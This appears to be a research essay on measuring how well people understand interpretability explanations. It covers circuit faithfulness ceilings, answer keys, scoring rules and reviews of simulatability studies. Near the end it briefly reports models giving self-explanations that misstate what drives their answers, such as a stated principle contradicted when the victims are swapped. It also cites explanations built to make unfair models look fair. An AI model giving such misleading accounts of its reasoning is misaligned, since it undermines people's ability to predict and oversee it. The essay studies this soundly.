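The empty circuit is what remains when everything is ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 if its average margin equals the model's.

Under mean ablation, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand scored 0.956. It gave the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two candidate names, the circuit gave the correct one on the remaining 85% or so of the model's errors.

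The consequences for a comprehension test depend on which prompts the tester uses. If *e* is the share of questions on which the model is wrong, then

ceiling = (1 − *e*) × agreement when the model is right + *e* × agreement when it is wrong.

On naturally drawn prompts, *e* is about 0.009, so a reader who follows this circuit perfectly can score at most 0.991 × 99.5% + 0.009 × 15.2%, or about 98.8%. If the tester picks prompts so that the model errs on half of them, this ceiling drops to about 57%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

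The calculation is an illustration. It takes the share of errors from all 100,000 prompts and the agreement rates from the smaller sample that Zhang and colleagues drew from those prompts. It also assumes that the explanation would lead to the same answers as running the circuit.

The table applies the same formula to other results from the study. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automated methods for finding circuits. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to switch off. Zhang and colleagues set all three to match the model's full output rather than the correct answer. In the docstring task, a small model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, choosing from 14 candidates. The model gets 35% of the prompts wrong.

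| Task and circuit | Ablation | *F* | Agreement, model right | Agreement, model wrong | Ceiling, natural prompts | Ceiling, half errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, by hand | Mean | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% | 57% |
| IOI, by hand | Resample | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% | 90.8% | 66% |
| IOI, ACDC | Mean | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% | 55% |
| IOI, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% | 70% |
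| IOI, Edge Pruning | Mean | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% | 55% |
| Docstring, by hand | Mean | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% | 62.5% | 56% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | Mean | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% | 66.9% | 68% |

The docstring results are probably the clearest evidence against using *F* as a ceiling. The handmade circuit has a nearly perfect score of 1.017 but gives the model's answer on fewer than two-thirds of ordinary prompts. The EAP-IG circuit scores only 0.651 but agrees with the model slightly more often.

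In the two rows for the handmade IOI circuit, changing the ablation from mean to resampled values lowers *F* and the ceiling on natural prompts but raises the ceiling on a test with many model errors, so neither ablation is consistently stricter.

EAP-IG does best on the model's IOI errors, but its circuit has 6,498 connections, compared with 402 for ACDC and about 260 for Edge Pruning. Nobody could read a diagram with that many arrows, so a tester who chose EAP-IG for its higher ceiling would probably lose more agreement to reader error than they gained.

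### Close calls and rare errors

The poor results on errors may be partly due to having too few errors among the examples used to find circuits, but that can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also used EAP-IG on multiple-choice science questions, where the Gemma model they tested got 38% of the examples used to find the circuit wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections still matched the model on 80.3% of its correct answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

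When the researchers made errors count for half of ACDC's objective on IOI, agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. By the same formula as before, the ceiling would rise from 54% to 64% on a test where half the items are errors, but fall from about 98% to 91% on natural prompts.

Another possibility is that model errors are mostly close calls, on which any approximate copy of the model would often give a different answer. To check this, Zhang and colleagues matched 805 of the 884 IOI errors with prompts that the model answered correctly and on which its preference was about equally strong, within 0.1 logits. In these pairs, the handmade circuit under mean ablation matched the model on 94.9% of the correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. If the circuit were just a noisy copy, it should have matched the model about equally often on both,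 so it seems to systematically favour the correct name. The gap remained for every IOI circuit and ablation in the study.

On the science questions, close calls explain much more. A circuit with 2% of Llama 3.1 8B's connections matched the model on 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors, but on only 46.7% of the correct answers that were as close as the errors. The circuit is unreliable on close calls whether or not the model gets them right, so a test full of close calls would have a low ceiling even if it included no model errors.

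### Restoring the missing parts

If a circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because it leaves something out, adding the missing parts should make it reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the handmade IOI circuit. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, and selected 63. They then froze the extended circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong.

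The original circuit reproduced 14.2% of these errors and the extended one reproduced 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The circuit's larger size doesn't fully explain the gain, because random additions of a similar structure reproduced only 17% to 41% of the errors. Adding a constant preference for the repeated name instead reproduced only 20.4% for the same loss of agreement on correct prompts. On another 5,200 prompts, the extended circuit's loss of agreement was somewhat larger, at 0.85 percentage points.

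The extended circuit matches the model on 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. The ceiling therefore rises only from 98.6% to 98.7% on natural prompts, but it rises from 57% to 87% on a test where the model gets half the prompts wrong. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement could easily decide that the additions weren't worth the extra complexity.

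Zhang and colleagues also investigated how the missing parts produce the errors. They do so partly through the S-inhibition heads. When the researchers fed the altered signal from these heads in the extended circuit to the name movers in the original circuit, the original circuit made the same mistake on 120 of the 137 prompts. The object word contributes to the errors. Changing what the added heads read from the object, for example from "bone" to "snack", restored the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts, although it isn't clear which property of the object matters.

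This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the object matters, though the two experiments tested it in different ways. "Could changing the object change the model's answer?" would also make a good test question. A reader who understood the published circuit would say no, but the evidence suggests that the model's answer does sometimes depend on the object. If so, the question is a *conflict item*, meaning that the explanation key and the model key give different answers to it.

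The second route starts in the first layer, where heads at the correct name's position alter how later heads retrieve that name. By itself, this route reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. These results show that researchers can sometimes recover errors a circuit misses, but they come from one circuit for one task and don't show that the same repair would work elsewhere.

### Easy and hard sets of questions

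A tester might well include many model errors in a test without meaning to. On ordinary IOI prompts, any English speaker can guess "Mary" without looking at the circuit, and would match GPT-2 Small about 99.1% of the time, slightly more often than a perfect reader of the circuit would. To find out whether the explanation helped, the tester needs questions with less obvious answers, and one easy way to get them is to choose prompts on which the model does something surprising. Such prompts make the test more informative, but they also lower the highest score that a perfect reader of the circuit could get.

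The ceiling also depends on the form of the readers' answer. Zhang and colleagues counted only the model's preference between two names, and GPT-2 Small was right on about 99.1% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on IOI. The two studies used different prompts, but the accuracy is probably lower partly because the model can fail in more ways when it may choose any next word. If readers also have to predict the next word freely, the model may be wrong on a much larger share of prompts, and the 15.2% agreement may not hold, because many of the errors may not be names.

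Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that different sentence templates led to different circuits, even for what a person would call the same task. In GPT-2 Small, on a subject-verb agreement task, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. A tester who measures the ceiling on one template and writes the questions in another may therefore have the wrong ceiling.

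### Which kind of faithfulness does a test need?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that there is no general answer to which of a circuit's many scores measures its true faithfulness. Everyone agrees that a faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but this leaves open what the explanation claims, which cases count as evidence for or against the claim, and how to combine those cases into one score. Researchers who make these choices differently are measuring different things, so better measurement would not make their scores converge.

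Shanklin and colleagues study explanations that highlight parts of the input, not circuits. Suppose an explanation highlights a few words in a review that a model rated as positive. This could mean that those words are enough to produce the rating, which researchers can test by deleting everything else. Or it could mean the rating depends on those words, which they can test by deleting only those words. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

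The scores so far in this section test whether a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, also tested whether the model depends on the circuit. When they removed the IOI circuit from GPT-2 Small, the performance of what remained was still related to the full model's, so some of the relevant information is outside the circuit. The circuit also failed their test of whether it and the model were equally likely to outperform each other, and it contained unnecessary connections. Still, it was more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the full model's connections, so it does capture part of how the model does the task.

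The other disagreements also fit this description. Miller and colleagues changed which cases counted as evidence when they changed the replacement values, and how to combine those cases when they changed the order of averaging. Shanklin and colleagues think we should settle such choices by asking what the explanation is for. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to applicants they reject, which by law must give the "principal reasons" for the decision. The purpose of the notices settles only some of the choices.

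A comprehension test settles more of the choices in measuring faithfulness than most uses of an explanation do. Readers use the explanation to predict particular answers, so the measure should be whether the model gives the answers the explanation implies. It should cover the test's own questions, including any interventions they describe, and count matches, because the tester marks readers the same way. Logit difference, KL divergence and the completeness scores of attribution graphs are still useful for building and comparing circuits, but none of them can provide the ceiling on readers' scores.

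The tester therefore needs to compare the explanation key with the model key on the actual questions. Keeping separate counts for the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, shows how much the ceiling would change with a different mix of the two. These counts are useful only if the questions include enough model errors. A random set of 100 IOI prompts would contain about one, and the tester would learn almost nothing from whether the circuit reproduced it.

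## What does scoring against the explanation's own claims show?

One way to isolate reader error is to score answers against the explanation's claims rather than the model's behaviour. Readers answer each question from the explanation alone, and the tester compares their answers with the explanation key, where "cannot tell" is sometimes correct. For example, the published IOI circuit implies that GPT-2 Small assigns a higher probability to the name that appears only once. A reader who answers with that name is correct, even on prompts where the model assigns a higher probability to the repeated name.

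When answers are scored against the explanation's own claims, gaps and mistakes in the circuit can't lower anyone's score. If the coding is accurate, a low score means that people misread the explanation or read too much into it, though a confusing diagram may be the cause.

### Tests in which the explanation is the whole model

Researchers first used this kind of marking on models simple enough to print on a page. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of displaying a classifier and measured people's accuracy, speed and confidence. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results. The participants, who had little experience, were faster, more accurate and more confident with tables than with trees or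 rules. They did worse on all three measures when the classifiers were larger, and they found logical questions about a classifier considerably harder than using it to classify a new case.

Piltaver and colleagues designed a similar survey for decision trees. One sample question asks whether a tree classifies people who smoke more than 15 cigarettes a day as likely to get cancer. The correct answer depends only on the tree, so if the tree puts heavy smokers in the low-risk group, the answer is no. But if the tree's classification matches medical knowledge, a reader can answer correctly without looking at the tree. They dealt with prior knowledge by using animal classification, a subject everyone knows about equally well.

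In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used an invented subject so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants read rules about which foods an alien likes in various settings, or which drugs treat its symptoms. A longer report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), explains that the researchers wrote these rules by hand. They told participants that a machine learning system had studied the aliens, but no trained model existed, so answers could be scored only against the rules.

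There were three tasks. In simulation, participants chose a food or drug that fitted the rules. In verification, they judged whether a suggested food or drug fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, one fact about the alien changed, and participants said whether the verdict on the suggestion would change as a result.

The tasks follow Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which proposed forward simulation. The alien rules are both the model and the explanation, so a tester can mark answers against either and get the same score. A circuit explanation can differ from the model, so a tester who uses the task for circuits has to choose which one to mark against.

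Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. Each newly defined concept in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, while each extra line added about one second. None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had asked people to put accuracy before speed.

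The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments that varied the length of the rules, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. This matters for circuits because most useful questions about them are counterfactual. Some readers will get these wrong simply because counterfactual reasoning is hard, so testers shouldn't compare scores on two diagrams unless the mix of questions is similar.

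People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept wherever it appeared than when they used a name defined elsewhere. This result may also apply to circuit diagrams, which rely heavily on named groups of features, though a reader may not need to look up a good label.

Lage and colleagues ensured that the rules answered every question. Their test could therefore detect misreading but not over-extending, since participants never had to recognise when the rules gave no answer.

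### Adding questions that the explanation leaves open

Xuan and colleagues included such questions in their experiment with exactly correct explanations. The participants were British crowd workers, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning. They read about a health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression for 101 participants and a decision tree for the other 99.

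Everyone saw four types of explanation:

- *Feature importance* is a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- A *decision surface* is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed.
- A *counterfactual* is a sentence that gives a change that would have reversed the prediction. One told a person rated high risk that a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have meant a low-risk rating.
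- *Model architecture* is the model itself, shown as a tree or as an equation with a table of coefficients.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement could be judged true or false from the explanation, and each participant saw either a true or a false version of it, chosen at random. For the other, the correct answer was "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows how much each measurement matters but not in which direction, so participants could not infer from it whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. Each explanation concerned a different disease and patient, so that participants couldn't carry information over from one to the next.

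| Explanation | Correct on settled statements | Correct on open statements |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues report the exact figures. The approximate ones are estimates from the coefficients of their regression.

Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%. The best result on open statements is only slightly above that, and the other three seem to be below it. So when an explanation gave no answer, people favored "true" or "false" rather than guessing at random.

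Participants' use of "cannot infer" supports the same conclusion. It was the correct answer to four of the eight questions, but they chose it only 1.875 times on average. Combined with the table, this implies that they chose it for about 28% of the open statements and 19% of the settled ones, so they were only slightly more likely to choose it when it was correct than when it was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people found easiest to understand were also the most misleading. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. On open statements, scores for feature importance and decision surfaces did not differ significantly from those for model architecture, so the pattern depends mostly on counterfactuals. People may have answered "cannot infer" more readily to every statement about counterfactuals, which would have lowered their score on settled statements and raised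 it on open ones without any difference in understanding.

The wording of the questions could have encouraged this. One statement about the counterfactual above was that lowering BMI to 30, with glucose unchanged, would have been enough to change the result to low risk. The answer key lists this statement as false, which follows if the counterfactual describes the smallest change that works. Otherwise, the change in BMI might have been enough. Participants also read a short description of each explanation, which may have made clear that the change was the smallest one. If it didn't, "cannot infer" was a reasonable answer, and the test marked careful readers wrong. Independent coders who saw only what participants saw would probably have noticed the problem.

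Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 72 for settled statements and 67 for open ones, a small drop considering that accuracy fell from about 64% to 28%. On settled statements, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, for all four types of explanation. On open statements, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who answered correctly, but the difference was significant only for feature importance and model architecture. A tester therefore can't detect over-extension by looking for low confidence.

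People who did well on settled statements did not do significantly better than others on open ones, so the tester can't assume that good readers will avoid errors on open statements. A test with only settled statements would miss most of the errors in this experiment.

### Three items for an invented circuit

Suppose a language model completes "one fox, two" with "foxes", and a diagram of how it does this has four boxes. Arrows run from "more than one" to "plural", from "plural" to "say -es", and from "ends in x" to "say -es", which leads to the output. According to the legend, an arrow means that suppressing the first box lowers the second on this prompt, and the diagram omits weak links.

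Readers judge each of these statements as true, false or "cannot tell from the diagram":

| Statement | Correct answer | Likely reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing "more than one" lowers "say -es". | True | The reader did not follow the chain through "plural". |
| Suppressing "ends in x" raises "say -es". | False | The reader misunderstood what an arrow means. |
| The model completes "one ox, two" with "oxen". | Cannot tell | The reader relied on English, or applied the diagram to a new prompt. |

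The ox question is a silent item because the diagram describes only the fox prompt. It is useful because the two ways of over-extending the diagram usually lead to different answers. People who rely on their knowledge of English will answer "true", while people who assume that the mechanism handles every word ending in x will expect "oxes" and answer "false".

A good silent item is about something readers might wrongly think the diagram shows. Few people would think it shows when the company trained the model, so a question about that would reveal very little. Silent items should also resemble the others in length and style, or readers will learn to recognise them by their wording.

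The diagram omits weak links, so a missing arrow doesn't rule out an effect. No arrow connects "ends in x" to "plural", but the correct answer to "Suppressing 'ends in x' has no effect at all on 'plural'" is "cannot tell". The answer would be "true" if the legend specified that the diagram showed every link. A test writer could easily mark the statement as true by mistake, because researchers prune nearly all published attribution graphs.

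The tester should report results for silent items separately. Someone who understood nothing and answered "cannot tell" every time would get one of these three items right, and would have got four of the eight right in Xuan and colleagues' experiment.

### Scoring silence and confidence

If a wrong answer loses no points, a reader who is slightly more inclined to say "true" than "cannot tell" will say "true". A penalty makes readers more careful. For example, the tester could give 1 point for any answer that matches the key, 0 for "cannot tell" on an item that the explanation settles, and −*c* for any other wrong answer.

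Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability *p* that the diagram implies "true" and 1 − *p* that it is silent. Answering "true" earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, and answering "cannot tell" earns 1 − *p*. It is therefore better to answer "true" only when

*p* > (1 + *c*) ÷ (2 + *c*).

With no penalty, the reader should answer "true" whenever *p* is above one half. A penalty of 1 point raises the threshold to two thirds, and a penalty of 2 points raises it to three quarters. Readers need to know the penalty in advance, because otherwise their scores will partly reflect their guesses about the marking. Tight time limits are also a bad idea. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people under time pressure preferred to guess rather than risk not answering.

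The penalty treats a reader who is barely over the threshold the same as one who is certain. If confidence matters, the tester can ask readers to divide 100% between "true", "false" and "cannot tell", and calculate a *Brier score*:

Brier score = Σ (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)².

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the reader gives to answer *i*, and *o*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Scores range from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

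Take a reader who gives the ox statement 70% for "true", 10% for "false" and 20% for "cannot tell". Since "cannot tell" is correct, the score is

0.7² + 0.1² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.64 = 1.14.

A more cautious reader who gives 40%, 10% and 50% scores 0.42. Someone with no idea who gives each answer a third scores 0.67, so the first reader's confidence led to a worse score than knowing nothing.

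The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that readers get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If a reader's true probabilities are *b*<sub>i</sub>, the expected score is

Σ (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>)² + Σ *b*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>i</sub>).

The reader can change only the first sum, which is smallest when every *f*<sub>i</sub> equals *b*<sub>i</sub>. Simpler rules often lack this property. Suppose the score were just the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. The reader who believes 70%, 10% and 20% would expect 0.54 points for reporting this honestly, but 0.70 for claiming to be 100% sure of "true".

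A single confidence rating, like the one in Xuan and colleagues' experiment, is not enough for this calculation. If someone answers "true" to a silent item with 60% confidence, the score is 0.72 if the other 40% belongs to "cannot tell" and 1.52 if it belongs to "false". Many people will find it tedious or confusing to give all three numbers, so the penalty is probably the better choice for a large test with members of the public.

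### Full marks on a false explanation

The main objection to this way of marking is that a reader can get a perfect score and still be wrong about the model. In the Llama example, a reader who understood the label "medication safety deflection" would expect more dangerous answers when researchers switch that group off. That prediction gets full marks under the explanation key, although the model gave no such answers.

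Better comprehension could even do harm in some cases. Xuan and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who deliberately built explanations that made unfair models look fair. People who interpreted these explanations correctly still couldn't see the unfairness, and they might have been more convinced than careless readers that the models were fair.

A measure of comprehension should allow for errors in the explanation. If a map shows a bridge that collapsed years ago, a person who plans a route across it has read the map correctly, and a test of map reading should give them the mark. Deducting it would blame the reader for the mapmaker's mistake and give an advantage to people who ignored the map and relied on what they already knew. Checking the map against the ground is the way to find the mapmaker's mistake.

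The objection is right about how testers should describe the results. Xuan and colleagues could treat a correct reading as correct knowledge of the model because their explanations were exact. With a circuit, a score of 90% on the explanation key means that people understood 90% of what the test asked about the diagram, and calling this "understanding the model" would be misleading.

This marking can also make an uninformative diagram look good. If a circuit's labels are so vague that they settle only 5 questions out of 100, a reader who always answers "cannot tell" will score 95%. The tester should therefore report both the readers' scores and the number of questions that the explanation settles.

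## What does scoring against the model's behaviour show?

A tester can instead mark readers' answers against what the model did. Readers who follow a false explanation lose marks, so this scoring detects bad explanations that marking against the explanation key misses. But it doesn't separate the explanation's faults from the reader's errors.

### Why test prediction?

People usually read explanations to predict what the model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, argue that we call a linear classifier interpretable because it is simple enough for us to predict its output on any input. If so, people who understand an explanation of a more complicated model should be able to predict that model's output too. This matters in practice because people who can predict a system know when to rely on it (*Do Models Explain Themselves?*).

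In most forward simulation tests, readers study several explained examples and then predict the model's output on new inputs, usually without being able to see the explanations, so they have to work out a general rule and remember it. Counterfactual simulation requires less memory because readers can still see the explained example, but the explanation has to cover the specific change.

### Three studies with human readers

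Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test for *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their 32 trained undergraduates made 2,166 predictions about small neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the model's output on the original input.

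Without explanations, the students were correct about 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual one. Only two of the five explanation methods produced a significant improvement in any comparison. LIME, which lists the words or facts that mattered most near one input, raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised it by 10 points in counterfactual tests. These two gains are weak evidence, because the paper makes 20 such comparisons and about one would be significant by chance if no explanation helped. The null results are also weak evidence, since the margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way.

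One question from the counterfactual test shows how hard it is to tell whether the reader or the explanation is responsible for a wrong answer. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. It switched to negative when the researchers changed the text to "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". After the students saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. One method had given the word "bittersweet" as its only condition for the positive rating, and the edit removed that word, so the explanation gave no prediction for the new text. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, which implied that the rating would stay positive, so a student who understood LIME perfectly would have got the question wrong.

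The students couldn't look back at the examples during the forward test, and some said they found it hard to remember what they had learned. The weak overall results could therefore come from readers forgetting, poor explanations or too small a sample, and the scores don't distinguish between these causes.

Colin and colleagues tried to remove the memory problem by letting people look back at the examples. They tested 1,150 people online, and about 240 passed the checks for each of three image classifiers. Participants saw example images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on new images. Most groups also saw heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifier, but only on the examples. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps of eye-catching regions unrelated to the classifier, in case any map at all made people pay more attention.

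| What the classifier distinguished | No map | Unrelated map | Best heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% |
| Two families of leaves | 75% | 77% | 85% |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 60% | 56% | 60% |

The figures are average accuracies over three rounds of testing. The heat maps helped a great deal with huskies and wolves because the classifier relied on the background, and a map that highlights the snow makes this clear. None of the six kinds of heat map helped with foxes.

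The researchers looked for the cause of the null result. The fox maps were no more complex than the others and did no worse on a standard faithfulness metric, which removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the classifier's score falls. But the highlighted regions looked very similar in the two species. A map can show that the classifier uses a fox's ears without showing which ear shape indicates which species, so someone who read it perfectly might still have to guess. Explanation incompleteness would then account for the null result. The evidence is only a correlation across six methods and three tasks, so readers may also have missed something that the maps did show.

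*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) came closer to ruling out false explanations. The study asked 173 people to predict whether a classifier would label a hotel review genuine or fake. Participants then edited each review to lower the classifier's confidence and watched its output change as they typed. One classifier was linear, meaning it added up a weight for each word. The highlighting in its explanations showed the true weights, so it couldn't misrepresent the model. Even so, people who saw the highlighting on practice reviews predicted the classifier correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who didn't.

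The highlights may have left too much out, because they covered only the words in the reviews that people saw. Even someone given all the weights would have to add up dozens of small numbers in their head to predict the label, so the task may have been too hard for a true explanation to help.

The results for the other classifier, a neural network called BERT, support this. Some participants saw highlights and lists of telltale words from a linear model that imitated BERT. On test reviews without these aids, their edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2 for people who never saw an explanation. But they were no better at predicting BERT's labels (55.7% versus 57.1%). They had learned something true about the model that the simulation test didn't detect. For the linear classifier, the benefit in editing was only about 3 points, and the margin of error just included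 zero.

### Letting readers decline to answer

These studies made people answer every question, so a silent explanation and a false one could both lower the score. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen and colleagues let readers decline. Their test of language models' explanations has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it might answer yes to "Can eagles fly?" because all birds can fly.
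2. Language models write related questions, such as "Can penguins fly?"
3. People judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each new question. If it doesn't, they mark the question *unsimulatable*. They may use common sense to fill gaps but must follow the explanation wherever it applies.
4. The model answers the new questions, and the researchers compare its answers with what people inferred.

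*Precision* is the share of matches among the questions that people could answer. In the notation for readers' answers and the model's behaviour,

precision = P(R(*x*) = M(*x*) given that R(*x*) ≠ ⊥).

On general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's.

Leaving out the unsimulatable questions helps separate coverage from correctness. Suppose an explanation settles six questions out of ten and is right about five of them. With careful readers, its precision would be 83%. If those readers had to guess on the other four and got two right, they would score 70%, the same as readers of an explanation that settles all ten questions and is wrong about three.

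The paper reports *generality* separately, as one minus the average similarity between pairs of simulatable questions. This measures how varied those questions are, not how many there are. An explanation that settles only two very different questions, with a similarity of 0.1, scores 0.9, while one that settles all ten, with an average similarity of 0.4, scores 0.6. A better measure of coverage is the share of questions that people found simulatable, which was about 59% for the general-knowledge questions in the main tests. Chen and colleagues report this share to compare ways of writing questions, not to grade explanations.

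Precision also doesn't separate misreading from falsehood, because it compares the model's answers with what readers inferred, not with what the explanation implies. "All birds can fly" implies that the model will answer that penguins can fly. If the model answers that they can't, a reader who followed the explanation makes a wrong prediction, which lowers precision and reveals the explanation's error. But a reader who ignored the explanation and remembered that penguins can't fly matches the model, which raises the explanation's precision. Readers can also raise precision by marking every difficult question as unsimulatable.

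People often disagreed about what an explanation implied. On the general-knowledge questions, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.27 on a task about which of two replies people would prefer. For example, one explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some people thought it settled whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it showed a method for answering such questions, while others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespans for turtles or sharks.

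Precision still varies with the quality of explanations. When the researchers forced models to justify answers they had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%. But this doesn't show how much of the 17-point shortfall from perfect precision in the normal condition came from people misreading the explanations.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, use a score similar to precision to test a system that verifies draft explanations of how AI players act in a survival game. The system splits each draft into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the game and running the player, and drops those that fail. A language model then derives five predictions from the finished explanation, and the researchers check them against the player's choices. Verification raised the share of correct predictions from 17% to 46%.

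An explanation could do well on such a test by making only a few safe claims, so Kim and colleagues also report a rating of informativeness. The rating was 0.90 out of 1 both with and without verification, so the system doesn't seem to have scored better by making explanations vaguer. But a language model assigns this rating based on how much relevant content an explanation contains, and it gave 0.90 to explanations whose predictions were mostly wrong. Together, the two scores therefore identify empty explanations but don't measure how much of the player's behaviour an explanation gets right. Using a fixed set of test situations for every explanation would help, as the researchers acknowledge.

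### Models explaining themselves

Chen and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, so it isn't clear how much of an 80% score on yes/no questions comes from the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) made that comparison with the same general-knowledge dataset in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, and practice may account for some of that. The explanations mainly raised people's confidence, from an average of 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

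Participants also wrote their reasons, which helps to show what went wrong on individual questions. One noted that an explanation about buying a Boeing 737-800 applied only "if all conditions align", and that the follow-up question had changed a condition, so this reader recognised that the explanation didn't cover the question. Another reader had to predict whether the model would call police work dangerous. The explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and the reader treated that comparison as enough to answer the question. Hong and Roth give this as an example of people dropping a correct answer because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail, which looks like over-extending.

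Language-model judges gained far more from explanations than people did, about 31 points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. The judges could decline to guess, and the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one type of yes/no question before it saw explanations, so part of its gain probably came from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, a judge's answer matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

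Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also found clear gains with machine readers. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two heart patients whose records differ in one or two details. Five other models predicted the second answer from the first, with and without the explanation. Their measure, *normalised simulatability gain*, is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

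If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

Most of this gain didn't depend on which model gave the explanation. When the researchers replaced the explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. A sensible argument for an answer seems to help with prediction even if it comes from a different model. So a tester can't conclude from readers' improvement that the explanation describes how this particular model works.

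About 6% to 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. When every reader makes the same mistake, the fault is more likely to lie in the explanation, though the predictors may share a bias. In one clear case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it swerved, although anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would carry on.

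Some null results seem to occur mostly because the explanations leave out the relevant information. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours from real conversations and found edits that changed those behaviours. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed its parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Three tools that describe a model's internal activity did not improve Claude's predictions, or those of predictors from two other companies.

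The likely reason is that the tools' descriptions mentioned both the cause and the effect but almost never connected them. For one tool, the descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Circuit diagrams show such links, so this result may not apply to them. Karvonen and colleagues also say they don't know the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

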